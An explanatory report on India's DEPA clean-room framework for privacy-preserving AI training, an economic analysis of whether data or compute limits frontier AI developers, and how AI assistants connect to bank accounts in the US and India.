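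The aim is to let start-ups, researchers and companies train models on data that hospitals, banks and public agencies now keep to themselves. The drafters call this a "Data Deadlock" and blame it on privacy risks, business risks, the lack of a framework that institutions trust, and the fact that institutions often lose more than they gain by sharing.

The system handles bulk records from which the institution has removed identifying details. The drafters warn that people can still be re-identified and that heavier anonymisation makes data less useful, so they add four technical parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure computing environment and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person.

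According to the Handbook, the system could help unlock 500 billion dollars of value from AI for India's economy by 2030, but nobody has yet tested this at scale. The Handbook also links the system to the small-business credit gap that NITI Aayog cited in 2020 to argue for the account aggregators. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the government plans pilots in finance and healthcare.

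### A training run, step by step

iSPIRT has published demonstration code, and one of its examples trains a model of credit risk on data from four providers. Suppose a start-up wanted to do this with four real lenders. Based on iSPIRT's descriptions, the run would go roughly as follows.

1. Each lender removes names and account numbers from its records and lists the dataset in a catalogue. A "data collaborative", a company that organises such projects, may do this for the lenders.
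2. The lenders and the start-up sign an electronic contract. It is a machine-readable agreement that states who may use which data, for what purpose, within what privacy limits and on what financial terms.
3. Each lender encrypts its dataset and uploads it. The start-up can encrypt its untrained model too, so that the lenders cannot copy it.
4. The clean room starts up inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is sealed off from the rest of the machine, including its operator. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code is running.
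5. A key service checks the attestation. If the code is the approved version and the contract's conditions hold, it releases the decryption keys in a form that works only inside that clean room.
6. The clean room decrypts the data, combines it and trains the model, adding noise and keeping a running total of the privacy budget it has spent.
7. The trained model leaves with a log of the run. Only the start-up can decrypt the model, and the records never leave in readable form.

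In iSPIRT's own account, the model and the encrypted data both travel to a clean room that may belong to a third company, and the data's holders keep control over the keys. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, was therefore a little imprecise when he summed this up at the launch by saying that "the model travels to the data".

Attestation lets a computer check which code is running, so that nobody has to take the lender's or start-up's word for it. Without it, an operator could swap in a program that copied the records. Somebody still has to establish that the code does what it should. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a similar system built at Google, says a person whose data is involved would need to see that the server runs programs built from published source code, that those programs perform only operations declared in advance, and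 that the operations give an appropriate level of privacy.

In iSPIRT's related system for running finished models, a not-for-profit body called Samyog approves the code and operates the key service. Samyog's administrators cannot read the keys because the service runs in sealed hardware. Borrowers would then have to trust the chip makers and Samyog's judgement about code, instead of each lender. That seems better, though sealed hardware can still leak information through side channels, such as the pattern in which a program reads memory.

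The protection also ends when the model leaves the clean room. The start-up could then use a credit model to pick targets for advertising. The contract would forbid this and the log would help to prove a breach, but stopping it would take ordinary legal enforcement. The volunteers who designed iSPIRT's provenance records accept that anyone outside the system can ignore its guardrails.

### The privacy budget

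Keeping the records sealed does not stop a model from giving them away through its answers. Differential privacy addresses this by making sure that no single person's record changes the result very much. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes the shop assistant. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

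P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number e is about 2.72. The privacy budget, ε, sets how far apart the two probabilities may be, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 borrowers default. If the lenders published that total, someone who knew whether each of the other 99 had defaulted could work out whether the shop assistant had. So before publishing, the lenders add a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped and has a spread proportional to 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published figure is typically off by about 1.4, and any given figure is at most 2.72 times as likely if she defaulted as if she did not.

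The table shows what this means for someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she defaulted. It ignores δ.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Largest possible ratio (e^ε) | Most certain the outsider can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that a privacy budget (ε) below 1 generally keeps the risk low. Many real systems use between 1 and 10. Tests suggest that a budget as high as 3 can still defeat attacks that try to tell whether someone's record was in the training data. But the formal guarantee at 3 would still allow an outsider to become 95% sure, so people's protection depends on attackers not improving much. The public learns little about a clean room's protection if it advertises "differential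 privacy" without publishing its ε.

The usual method for training caps how far any one record can move the model in each step, then adds noise to hide the remaining effect. In the toy model above, a cap of 1 would have let the shop assistant's record move w by 1 instead of 5. This also partly solves the withdrawal problem, because if the budget is small, the finished model is close to what it would have been without her, and there is less of her influence to remove if she withdraws. The guarantee weakens as more people leave together, because for k people the ratio becomes e^(kε).

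Noise makes models less accurate, especially for small groups. An error of 1.4 defaults barely changes the default rate in a group of 10,000 borrowers, but in a group of 20 with 2 defaults, it could move the measured rate from 10% to anywhere between 3% and 17%. iSPIRT argues that relying on consent would leave poor rural patients out of medical models. Heavy noise could make models less accurate for the same patients if only a few of them are in the data.

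The privacy budget can also run out. In the simplest accounting, the ε of each run adds up, so a hospital that allows a total of 3 can take part in six runs that each use 0.5. More careful accounting allows more runs, but under iSPIRT's design training has to stop once the budget is used up. This means the data is no longer quite nonrival, since each developer who trains on the hospital's records leaves less of the budget for the next. Whoever decides which developers go first will have some of the power the hospital had when it refused to share its records.

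### What is running today

iSPIRT's most impressive number comes from its system for running models, not for training them. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*, that system processed more than 2 million private inferences in its first two weeks of real use, and 99% of them took less than a tenth of a second.

All of these came from one bank and one financial technology (fintech) company, and each only checked whether a customer of the fintech already had an account at the bank. The fintech sends the customer's encrypted details to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list, and gets back a yes or a no. The bank never sees the details, so it does not have to manage consent for people who are not its customers.

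This service is useful and shows that clean rooms can handle routine banking traffic, at an average of about two checks a second. But no model learned from those 2 million checks, because the design prevents models from retaining the data they process. Assessing loans this way would remove most of the worry about what lenders do with a borrower's statement afterwards. It would also stop lenders from using the statement to improve their models, so the better a clean room enforces the borrower's consent, the less training data the loan produces.

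The training system is less advanced. iSPIRT's code page, *DEPA for Training*, describes the software as a work in progress and warns against using it in production. It includes three demonstrations with differential privacy.

| Demonstration | Data providers | Type of model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 3 | Small neural network | Yes-or-no prediction |
| Brain scans | 4 | Image network | Marking out regions of a scan |
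| Credit risk | 4 | Decision trees | Yes-or-no prediction |

Two more use standard image datasets used for practice, and no differential privacy. These models are modest by current standards. iSPIRT's project update, *DEPA-Training*, still listed support for adapting language models as work to be done.

The developer has to arrange the computing power. To try the interactive demonstration, a user needs a signed contract and a paid account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In slides from 2022, Microsoft presented clean rooms as the next stage of DEPA, with loan processing as an example. Other clouds could host the system, since most now offer sealed hardware, built on chips from Intel, AMD, Nvidia and companies that design Arm-based chips. But the shared part of the design covers contracts, code and safeguards, while the machines are still commercial products.

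### Companies that can read what they collect

India can keep data sharing separate from AI training because its aggregators cannot read the data they carry. In the UK, Brazil, South Korea and the US, a company that fetches records for millions of customers can read them. It could train AI on the records it keeps without using a clean room, although privacy law or its contracts may forbid this.

Payment companies are in an even better position, because the records are their own. Stripe, an American payments company, announced in May 2025 that it had trained a model on tens of billions of transactions. It reported that the model raised its detection of card testing, in which fraudsters test stolen card numbers on small purchases, from 59% to 97% of attacks on its large customers. Stripe measured this itself, and fraud detection is a narrow task, but the result illustrates what one company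 can do with a complete set of records without needing customers to send them.

Indian rules stop aggregators from reading the data they transmit, which protects borrowers and keeps the aggregators from becoming large holders of data themselves. The drawback is that nobody in the network has a dataset like Stripe's, so a start-up that wants one has to go to the institutions.

### The critics and iSPIRT's replies

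iSPIRT has replied to three objections to the Handbook. The most serious is that it sidelines consent. iSPIRT answers with its usual warning that consent alone protects people poorly, and argues that training across millions of records makes individual requests impractical. It adds that developers must still obtain consent where the law requires it.

The reply is right about the weakness of consent, but it leaves open when the law requires it. Privacy law may no longer apply to a record if institutions can truly remove its link to a person, but the Handbook says that simple anonymisation fails. In iSPIRT's example of a good use, three drug companies want to pool trial data from patients who agreed to share it only with the company running their trial. The companies can no longer reach many of these patients, and iSPIRT presents the clean room as the solution. That might be reasonable to allow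 for a rare disease, with an ethics committee overseeing it. But someone else would then be deciding for the patients, and the case for allowing it should rest on who that is.

Critics also say there is little new here. Finland set up a national service for reusing health data, Findata, in 2019, England's NHS has secure data environments, and the Penn Medicine brain-tumour study had already trained a model across many institutions. iSPIRT concedes that the components are old but says the combination is new. Its better argument is that a standard contract, which any hospital and any developer can sign, would spare the next project most of the negotiating that the Penn study needed. Originality matters less than whether hospitals' lawyers will accept the standard terms, which the pilots should show.

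The last objection is that the people whose data trains the models get nothing. iSPIRT replies that a single person's data is worth almost nothing, but that data collaboratives could bargain for many people at once and share out royalties. Yet iSPIRT also expects most collaboratives to be for-profit companies that sign agreements with the institutions holding the data, collect payment from developers and pass it back to those institutions, though it says the system does not impose any one business model. iSPIRT suggests that a hospital could spend its royalties on its patients or give them priority access to a new treatment. But the hospital could also keep the money, and the patients would have no contract to enforce.

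## Is data or compute the scarcer input to advanced AI?

If India's clean rooms work, hospitals and banks may let start-ups train models on records they now keep to themselves. This would affect who controls the most capable AI only if data limits developers more than compute does.

### What makes an input binding

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on compute (C) and data (D), output is

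Q = [½·C^ρ + ½·D^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and data can replace each other. When σ is close to zero, more of one input is of little use without more of the other, as with bicycle wheels and frames. When σ is above 1, a developer with plenty of one input can manage with little of the other.

Suppose a developer starts with one unit of data and one unit of compute, which together produce an output of 1, and then gets more data but no more compute.

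| Elasticity (σ) | Output if data doubles | Output if data becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Up 17% | Up 19% |
| 0.76 | Up 39% | About 9 times the starting level |
| 2 | Up 46% | Rises without limit |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, ρ is −4. As data grows, D^−4 shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed (½)^(−1/4), or 1.19. The first doubling of data achieves nearly all of that gain. A single doubling has similar effects at elasticities of 0.76 and 2, and the difference becomes large only when one input grows far more than the other.

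Which input is scarce depends on how much of each the developer has, as well as on the elasticity of substitution between them. If the elasticity is still 0.2 but the developer starts with four units of data and one of compute, doubling the data adds 0.1% to output, while doubling the compute adds 97%. If the developer instead had four units of compute and one of data, data would limit output.

### What is known about the real elasticity

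Nobody has measured the elasticity between compute and data for the companies that train the most capable models. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) explains that this would require knowing what each company trained on, how good its models were and how much they earned, which companies do not publish. The closest available evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs.

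The best-known scaling law, called Chinchilla, came out in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text:

loss = floor + a/n^α + b/d^β

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and d is the number of tokens it trains on. A larger model reduces the first fraction, while more data reduces only the second. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates that this law implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76, which makes the two inputs complements.

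The first problem with using that number here is that the formula could not have produced an elasticity above 1. When the two exponents are equal, σ is 1/(1 + α), which is below 1 for any positive α. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula covering data, training steps and model size, and says that computer scientists seem to assume implicitly that the inputs are complements. The assumption is not arbitrary, since that similar formula predicted the results of fine-tuning an image model well, including held-out runs.

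The other problem is that 0.76 applies to model size and data, whereas a developer buys compute. Training takes roughly 6 × n × d arithmetic operations, so more data requires more compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train on more text only by making the model smaller, and beyond some point that makes the model worse. Once a developer has as much text as its compute can use well, more text of the same quality does not help. Better text could still help by replacing the worst of its existing text.

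*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and AI researchers' labour. One specification gave 2.58, meaning that each can easily replace the other, while another gave a result indistinguishable from zero. If the choice of model matters that much for labour, a single estimate of the elasticity between data and compute would deserve little trust.

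### Can compute stand in for data?

The simplest way to replace data with compute is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on fresh text. Further passes help noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the gains end at around forty.

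After too many passes over the same text, a model starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested this with 200 million tokens. Repeating the data too many times made a model with 300 million parameters worse, and larger models did not help much. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with settings tuned for each size.

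Better methods can push that limit back. In a contest called Slowrun, entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time, and the lowest loss wins. *q0* (2026) starts from a baseline that, trained on those 100 million tokens, does as well as a standard reference model trained on 1 billion. In this setting, compute and better training methods have replaced nine tenths of the data, and the new method in *q0* improves on that baseline.

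These models are tiny, though. A training set for a leading model is probably several hundred thousand times as large as Slowrun's, and nobody has shown that the same tricks would let a developer do without nine tenths of its text at that scale. They would also make compute scarcer, since each pass over the text uses as much compute as the first.

Developers can also use compute to produce new data. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* lists three methods: training in a simulated environment, letting a model play against itself, and having models write training text, known as synthetic data. The paper describes synthetic data as in effect substituting compute for training data, and cites a 2024 forecast that about 70% of the data for GPT-5 would be synthetic.

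Using compute to generate training data works best where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a programming problem a thousand times, and a program can keep the attempts that pass the tests. Someone has to write the problems and tests, but each can yield a large amount of training material. The method works less well for facts about the world, because a model that has never seen the records of patients with a rare disease cannot discover by practice how they respond to a drug.

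### How much text is left?

The strongest argument that data will be the scarcer input is based on growth rates. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially, so data is "the true limiting factor" in the long run. It treats compute as effectively unlimited because a developer can add chips or train for longer. But chips cost money, and a developer that trains for three times as long releases its model later than its rivals.

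Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for the gains from training on the same text more than once. Their research group, Epoch AI, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

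In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. If all of Grok 4's compute went on a single pass over fresh text, the training set would be about 40 trillion tokens. The real figure is probably lower, because developers also use compute for practice tasks that involve no new text. But companies disclose little about their newest models, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

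The compute used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If developers split that growth evenly between larger models and more data, the data they need grows by the square root of 5, or about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, going from 40 trillion to 300 trillion tokens takes about two and a half years, so ordinary text could realistically run short this decade.

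Two Epoch AI reports are, on balance, more reassuring about 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, counts images, audio and video as well as text, and estimates that there will be enough data for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. *AI in 2030* expects the largest models in 2030 to need about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which would be around 5 × 10²⁹ operations. That is about eight times what the data could support at the low end of the range, but far less than it could support at the high end. Epoch AI concludes that finding the data may be difficult but that synthetic and multimodal data should be enough.

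Text can also be scarce for legal reasons. *Concentrating Intelligence* cites a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the software that collects web pages, and notes that large technology companies restrict outsiders' access to data on their own platforms. Google and Meta can train on material that their rivals cannot collect. Newcomers may therefore run short of data well before the incumbents do.

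### Who has the compute?

The rising price of compute is the clearest sign that it is scarce now. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen by about 30%, and suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were the main cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal model in which the number of tokens the world's chips can generate for users grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

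Much of the shortage of computing power is in running models for customers. More training data cannot directly relieve that shortage, but the shortage still limits training because the same company has to divide its chips between training models and running them.

The best-known AI developers used a minority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates below are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The range for Google DeepMind comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

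| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The mix of chips in its data centres, whose total power it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million | How Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Its total across several cloud companies |
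| Meta's frontier laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | How Meta divides about 2.3 million between AI research and its advertising and content feeds |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Smaller sites outside its main data centres |

OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute is about 10% to 15%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the world total. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were working, and if it takes two, about 12 million were. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of the larger figure and 14% of the smaller.

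OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of AI compute, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had about another 15%. These five best-resourced developers therefore had 35% to 45%, which is why Epoch AI says they probably had less than half. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that compute could add up to 5 points, bringing the top of the range to about half. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

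Compute can be scarce even if the leading developers hold less than half of it. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller language models and scientific software, and its owners would have to give it up or be outbid. But a share below half leaves the leaders room to grow faster than the industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute for training the leading models. If the top two developers held 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. Once they could no longer grow by taking a larger share, their growth would depend on how quickly the industry can make chips, and compute would limit them more than it does now.

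### What the spending shows

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Plans have since risen, and Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion this year. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's output.

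AI developers mostly rent their computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

There is no comparable figure for data. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers. They also pay for practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task and get a score. But Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, lists only compute and, where possible, staff separately from other costs, so it does not show how much they spend on data.

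A company that could improve its models more cheaply by buying data would move money from chips to data until an extra dollar improved them equally either way. The enormous spending on chips therefore suggests that buying more compute still improves models substantially. That spending shows less about data that nobody will sell at any price, such as hospital records, because developers cannot buy them however useful they would be.

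Hao and Merrill use training spending to test whether data or compute is scarcer. In their model, a company with a fixed amount of data should spend less on training as chips improve, because it has no reason to build a larger model and the computation gets cheaper. A company limited by compute should spend more. Spending has risen steeply, which fits a shortage of compute, but companies could also be overspending or continuing to find more data.

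Under one model's default assumption about demand, a profit-maximising company should raise its training budget at most about 4.1-fold a year. This is less than the fivefold growth in training compute, which raises a concern about overspending, but the limit applies to dollars, and compute gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which is within the limit. The model also assumes a single company with no competitors and free training data, so it only loosely supports the argument that compute is the scarcer input.

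### Cheap models, expensive inputs

In some ways, the market for AI models is easier to enter than would be expected if compute were the scarcer input. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best quality at one or more price levels rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and few kept that position for more than several months.

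The inputs to AI are far more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD expects concentrated inputs to pose a growing risk to competition, despite the lively market for models.

Korinek and Vipra's account of costs explains how both can be true. Open models that anyone can download let companies enter the market without paying for training. At the top, each generation of models costs more to train, so the market can support fewer companies unless demand grows as quickly. xAI reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding in March 2023, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can compete. But xAI could also train on posts from the social network X, with which it had a close relationship, so it is unclear how much of its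 success came from money and how much from data.

Others treat the two inputs as equally important. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that data and compute are both decisive barriers to entry. They acknowledge that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, narrowed the gap in 2025 with a design that needed less compute, but they think this lowered the barrier only slightly. They also cite Abbott and Marar, who think fears of a data monopoly are exaggerated because of open data, synthetic data and better algorithms. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) names data, compute and the models themselves as the three chokepoints.

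Companies can rent chips, but access to the best private data often depends on owning the business that produces it. Data can therefore be the greater barrier in a particular field, even if compute limits the industry as a whole.

### How much text could the Indian network supply?

By March 2026, customers of India's account aggregators had linked 284.6 million accounts. Suppose each account records 360 transactions a year, about one a day, and each transaction takes 20 tokens to write out, including the date, amount, payee and balance. Both of these figures are assumptions. The total is

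284.6 million × 360 × 20 ≈ 2 trillion tokens a year

With 100 transactions of 15 tokens each, the total would be about 0.4 trillion, and with 1,000 transactions of 30 tokens, about 8.5 trillion.

Two trillion tokens is only about 5% of the 40 trillion tokens estimated above for a recent leading model, and less than 1% of the stock of public text. It is close to the 1.87 trillion words (perhaps 2.5 trillion tokens) that *Concentrating Intelligence* gives for Google's FLAN, the language model with the most training data in its list.

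The network's encryption and purpose limits prevent a developer from pooling all of these records. If one could, and the records were as useful as ordinary web text, adding their 2 trillion tokens to 40 trillion would reduce the data part of the loss, b/d^β, by about 1.4%, with β = 0.285 from the 2022 scaling law.

The actual gain would be much smaller, because bank records are a poor source for learning language or reasoning. The shop assistant's statement shows the same salary, rent and phone bill every month. A model would learn the layout of a bank statement from a tiny fraction of the records, and much of the rest would be unpredictable reference numbers and amounts. Scaling laws count all tokens equally, but a model learns very different things from a page of a chemistry textbook and a page of card payments.

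For a narrow task, data is instead the scarcer input. Stripe's results suggest that a model for spotting stolen cards needs transaction records, and a chemistry textbook would not help. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes training data from input data. Training data mainly helps companies enter a market, while input data, which a finished model works on, affects the cost and quality of services in existing markets. The statement the shop assistant sends to a lender is input data.

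### The kinds of data that may still bind

Even if compute limits the industry overall, developers may be short of particular kinds of data that they cannot easily buy or replace with synthetic text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* names high-quality code, mathematical text, medical data and languages other than English. These shortages are probably easing fastest for code and mathematics, where a computer can often check a model's own attempts.

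Data shortages are harder to overcome for many languages, which matters for India. The OECD reports that most models still do not support many languages, and that they perform much worse in the languages they do support than in English. Text in a related or widely used language can partly make up for the shortage, but a developer that wants a model to understand a farmer's spoken question in a small regional language still needs recordings of people speaking it.

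Medical records and companies' internal documents are private, so a developer usually needs the holder's agreement to use them. Clean rooms also make the most sense for these records. A hospital's scans could greatly improve a diagnostic model while adding almost nothing to the total number of tokens.

Records of people working with AI systems may be the most valuable data. Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to fix a bug, rejects its first attempt, explains what went wrong and accepts the second. The record shows where the model failed, what the programmer wanted instead and which answer worked. The company that runs the model has this record but its rivals do not, much as a bank has its own customers' transactions. More customers produce more records, which could improve the model and attract more customers.

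The OECD lists among the risks to competition a feedback loop in which user data improves a model and the better model attracts more users. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought this loop mattered less, because user data was not then the main source of improvement. They also cite Gans's finding that such a loop can favour companies that are behind, if each additional record improves a model much less than the one before. The 2024 judgement may be out of date, because AI agents now carry out long tasks, and the record of a day's work on a software project contains much more information than a short chat.

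## Would wider data sharing change who controls advanced AI?

Most data-sharing rules cover records held by banks, hospitals or search engines, and few cover the records that AI companies collect from their own users. People disagree about how such rules affect the concentration of AI. iSPIRT argues that easier access to institutional data lets smaller developers compete. But shared data may be most useful to companies that already have the compute and customers to exploit it, so sharing could strengthen them. Sharing might also let many more companies build AI applications without changing who controls frontier models.

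### Why the same data can help newcomers or leaders

iSPIRT gives two reasons to expect a more equal market. One is access to institutional records through clean rooms, and the other is the cost of safety. Suppose privacy safeguards cost every developer 10 million rupees a year. A start-up with sales of 50 million rupees spends a fifth of its income on them, and a company with sales of 50 billion spends 0.02%. If public infrastructure supplies the safeguards, most of that handicap goes away. The argument is sound for privacy and permitted use, but developers of the most capable models have other safety costs, such as testing for dangerous abilities, that a clean room does nothing to reduce.

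Large developers can use the same infrastructure. iSPIRT says any data provider can contract with any innovator, including across borders, and it expects groups of data holders to bargain with "global AI labs". Frontier developers are therefore among the likely customers.

Which developer gains more from data sharing depends on which was short of data. The table shows the effect of giving a large and a small developer one extra unit of data each, using the formula for combining compute and data with an elasticity of 0.2.

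| Starting position | Developer | Compute | Data | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer short of data | Large | 4 | 1 | 1.19 | 2.34 |
| | Small | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Large developer has plenty | Large | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| | Small | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

The ratio of the large developer's output to the small one's rises from about 1.2 to 2 in the upper case and falls from more than 13 to 4 in the lower case.

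iSPIRT's argument needs something like the lower case. But hospital scans are new to nearly everyone, so the two developers would start level, as in the upper case, and the one with more compute would get more out of them. The exception is a task that needs so little compute that both have enough, and many medical tasks are probably like that.

In protein science, open data let smaller groups build models similar to a large company's within a few years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, on a public archive of known structures that any laboratory could download. Training took a few weeks on about 128 cores of Google's own chips. A well-funded university could have matched that, so DeepMind's lead came mostly from its staff and methods. An academic group led from Columbia University rebuilt the system in 2022, and researchers at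 MIT released an open model in 2024 that was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. This is encouraging for narrow scientific models, but copying a general-purpose model takes far more compute.

### Assistants that read American bank accounts

Bank data sharing illustrates the advantage of a recipient that already has many users. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting its Pro subscribers in the US connect their accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, one of the companies that link American apps to banks. In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance. India's personal-finance apps had 59.6 million users in total by FY26. The two counts are not directly comparable, since asking a question is easier than linking an account, but a start-up would have to attract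 users whom ChatGPT already has.

Anthropic followed on 5 November, also through Plaid. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | US users, on free and paid personal plans | US users on three paid plans, as a beta release |
| What the company receives | Balances, transactions, investments and loans, where the bank supplies them, plus an Experian credit report if the user connects it | Balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions |
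| Can this feature move money? | No | No |
| Training on conversations | Follows the user's general ChatGPT setting | None for chats inside the finance section, and the user's general setting elsewhere |
| After the user disconnects | OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but past chats remain until the user deletes them | Claude can no longer see the account |

Other companies offer similar links. Perplexity, an AI search company, connects to bank, card and loan accounts through Plaid, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that Gemini, Google's assistant, can analyse spending through Google Wallet, and that Bank of America has warned customers against giving AI assistants their banking passwords. With the Plaid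 connections, customers sign in to the bank themselves, so they don't give the assistant their passwords.

ChatGPT's agents will also be able to make purchases for users through a separate Wallet feature, according to Bonk's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

These connections add little to anyone's training data. Even all the records in India's network would amount to about 5% of a recent training set, and a model would learn little about language from them. The AI companies instead gain a more useful product, which brings them more users and more records of how people use it.

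Data also flows mostly one way, from banks to AI companies. A ChatGPT user can mention that she owes her parents money or is saving for a car, and OpenAI can store this as a "financial memory" for later conversations. Her bank doesn't receive this information, and neither does a rival assistant unless she repeats or exports it. Sharing therefore combines bank records that used to belong to one company with information that only the AI company holds. This is the best evidence so far for the view that sharing strengthens companies with users.

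### India's longer route

ChatGPT's and Claude's own finance features do not operate in India. The country's account aggregator network admits only regulated financial institutions, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could join it as it stands. Indians can still get their records to an AI assistant through a financial app.

INDmoney's *Ask Claude anything about your investments* describes how a customer can link her account to Claude. She signs in on the investment app's own page, sees a list of the data Claude asked for, and approves it. Claude can then look up her savings, fixed deposits, shares, loans and card dues, but cannot trade or move money. INDmoney logs each request and says it does not sell the data or train models on it.

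That promise binds INDmoney. Anthropic's exclusion of chats from training covers only its American finance section, so whether Anthropic can train on an Indian customer's conversation depends on her general privacy setting with the company. She has to check both companies' terms to know what happens to her records.

If an app of this kind collected her bank balances through the account aggregator network, the consent artefact would cover only the app. Her later approval of the assistant is a separate permission, and no aggregator checks it against a fair-use template. Cancelling the original consent would stop the app from fetching more data, but figures already quoted in a chat would stay there.

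Sahamati's *A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem* is a draft, open for comment, on how to govern agents that act on customers' financial data. Sahamati's laboratory also builds AI tools for the network with Google Cloud, according to Entrepreneur. That arrangement gives a very large technology company a role in the network, although it does not make Google a data user.

### More applications, few models behind them

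Connections like these support the view that sharing mostly spreads applications. Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, lets customers query their portfolios from Claude and several programming tools. In the US, First Internet Bank's *AI-driven Banking Insights* offers read-only links to Claude and ChatGPT, so a small bank can give customers an AI adviser without building one. According to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026), Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for other companies, has arranged with Plaid for its agents to ask for access to a bank account during a conversation, such as one about refinancing a loan.

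Many of these links use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside data. An open standard makes it easier for a bank or an app to change models later. But for now, the links from INDmoney and First Internet Bank connect to assistants made by frontier developers, so each new application increases use of those developers' products.

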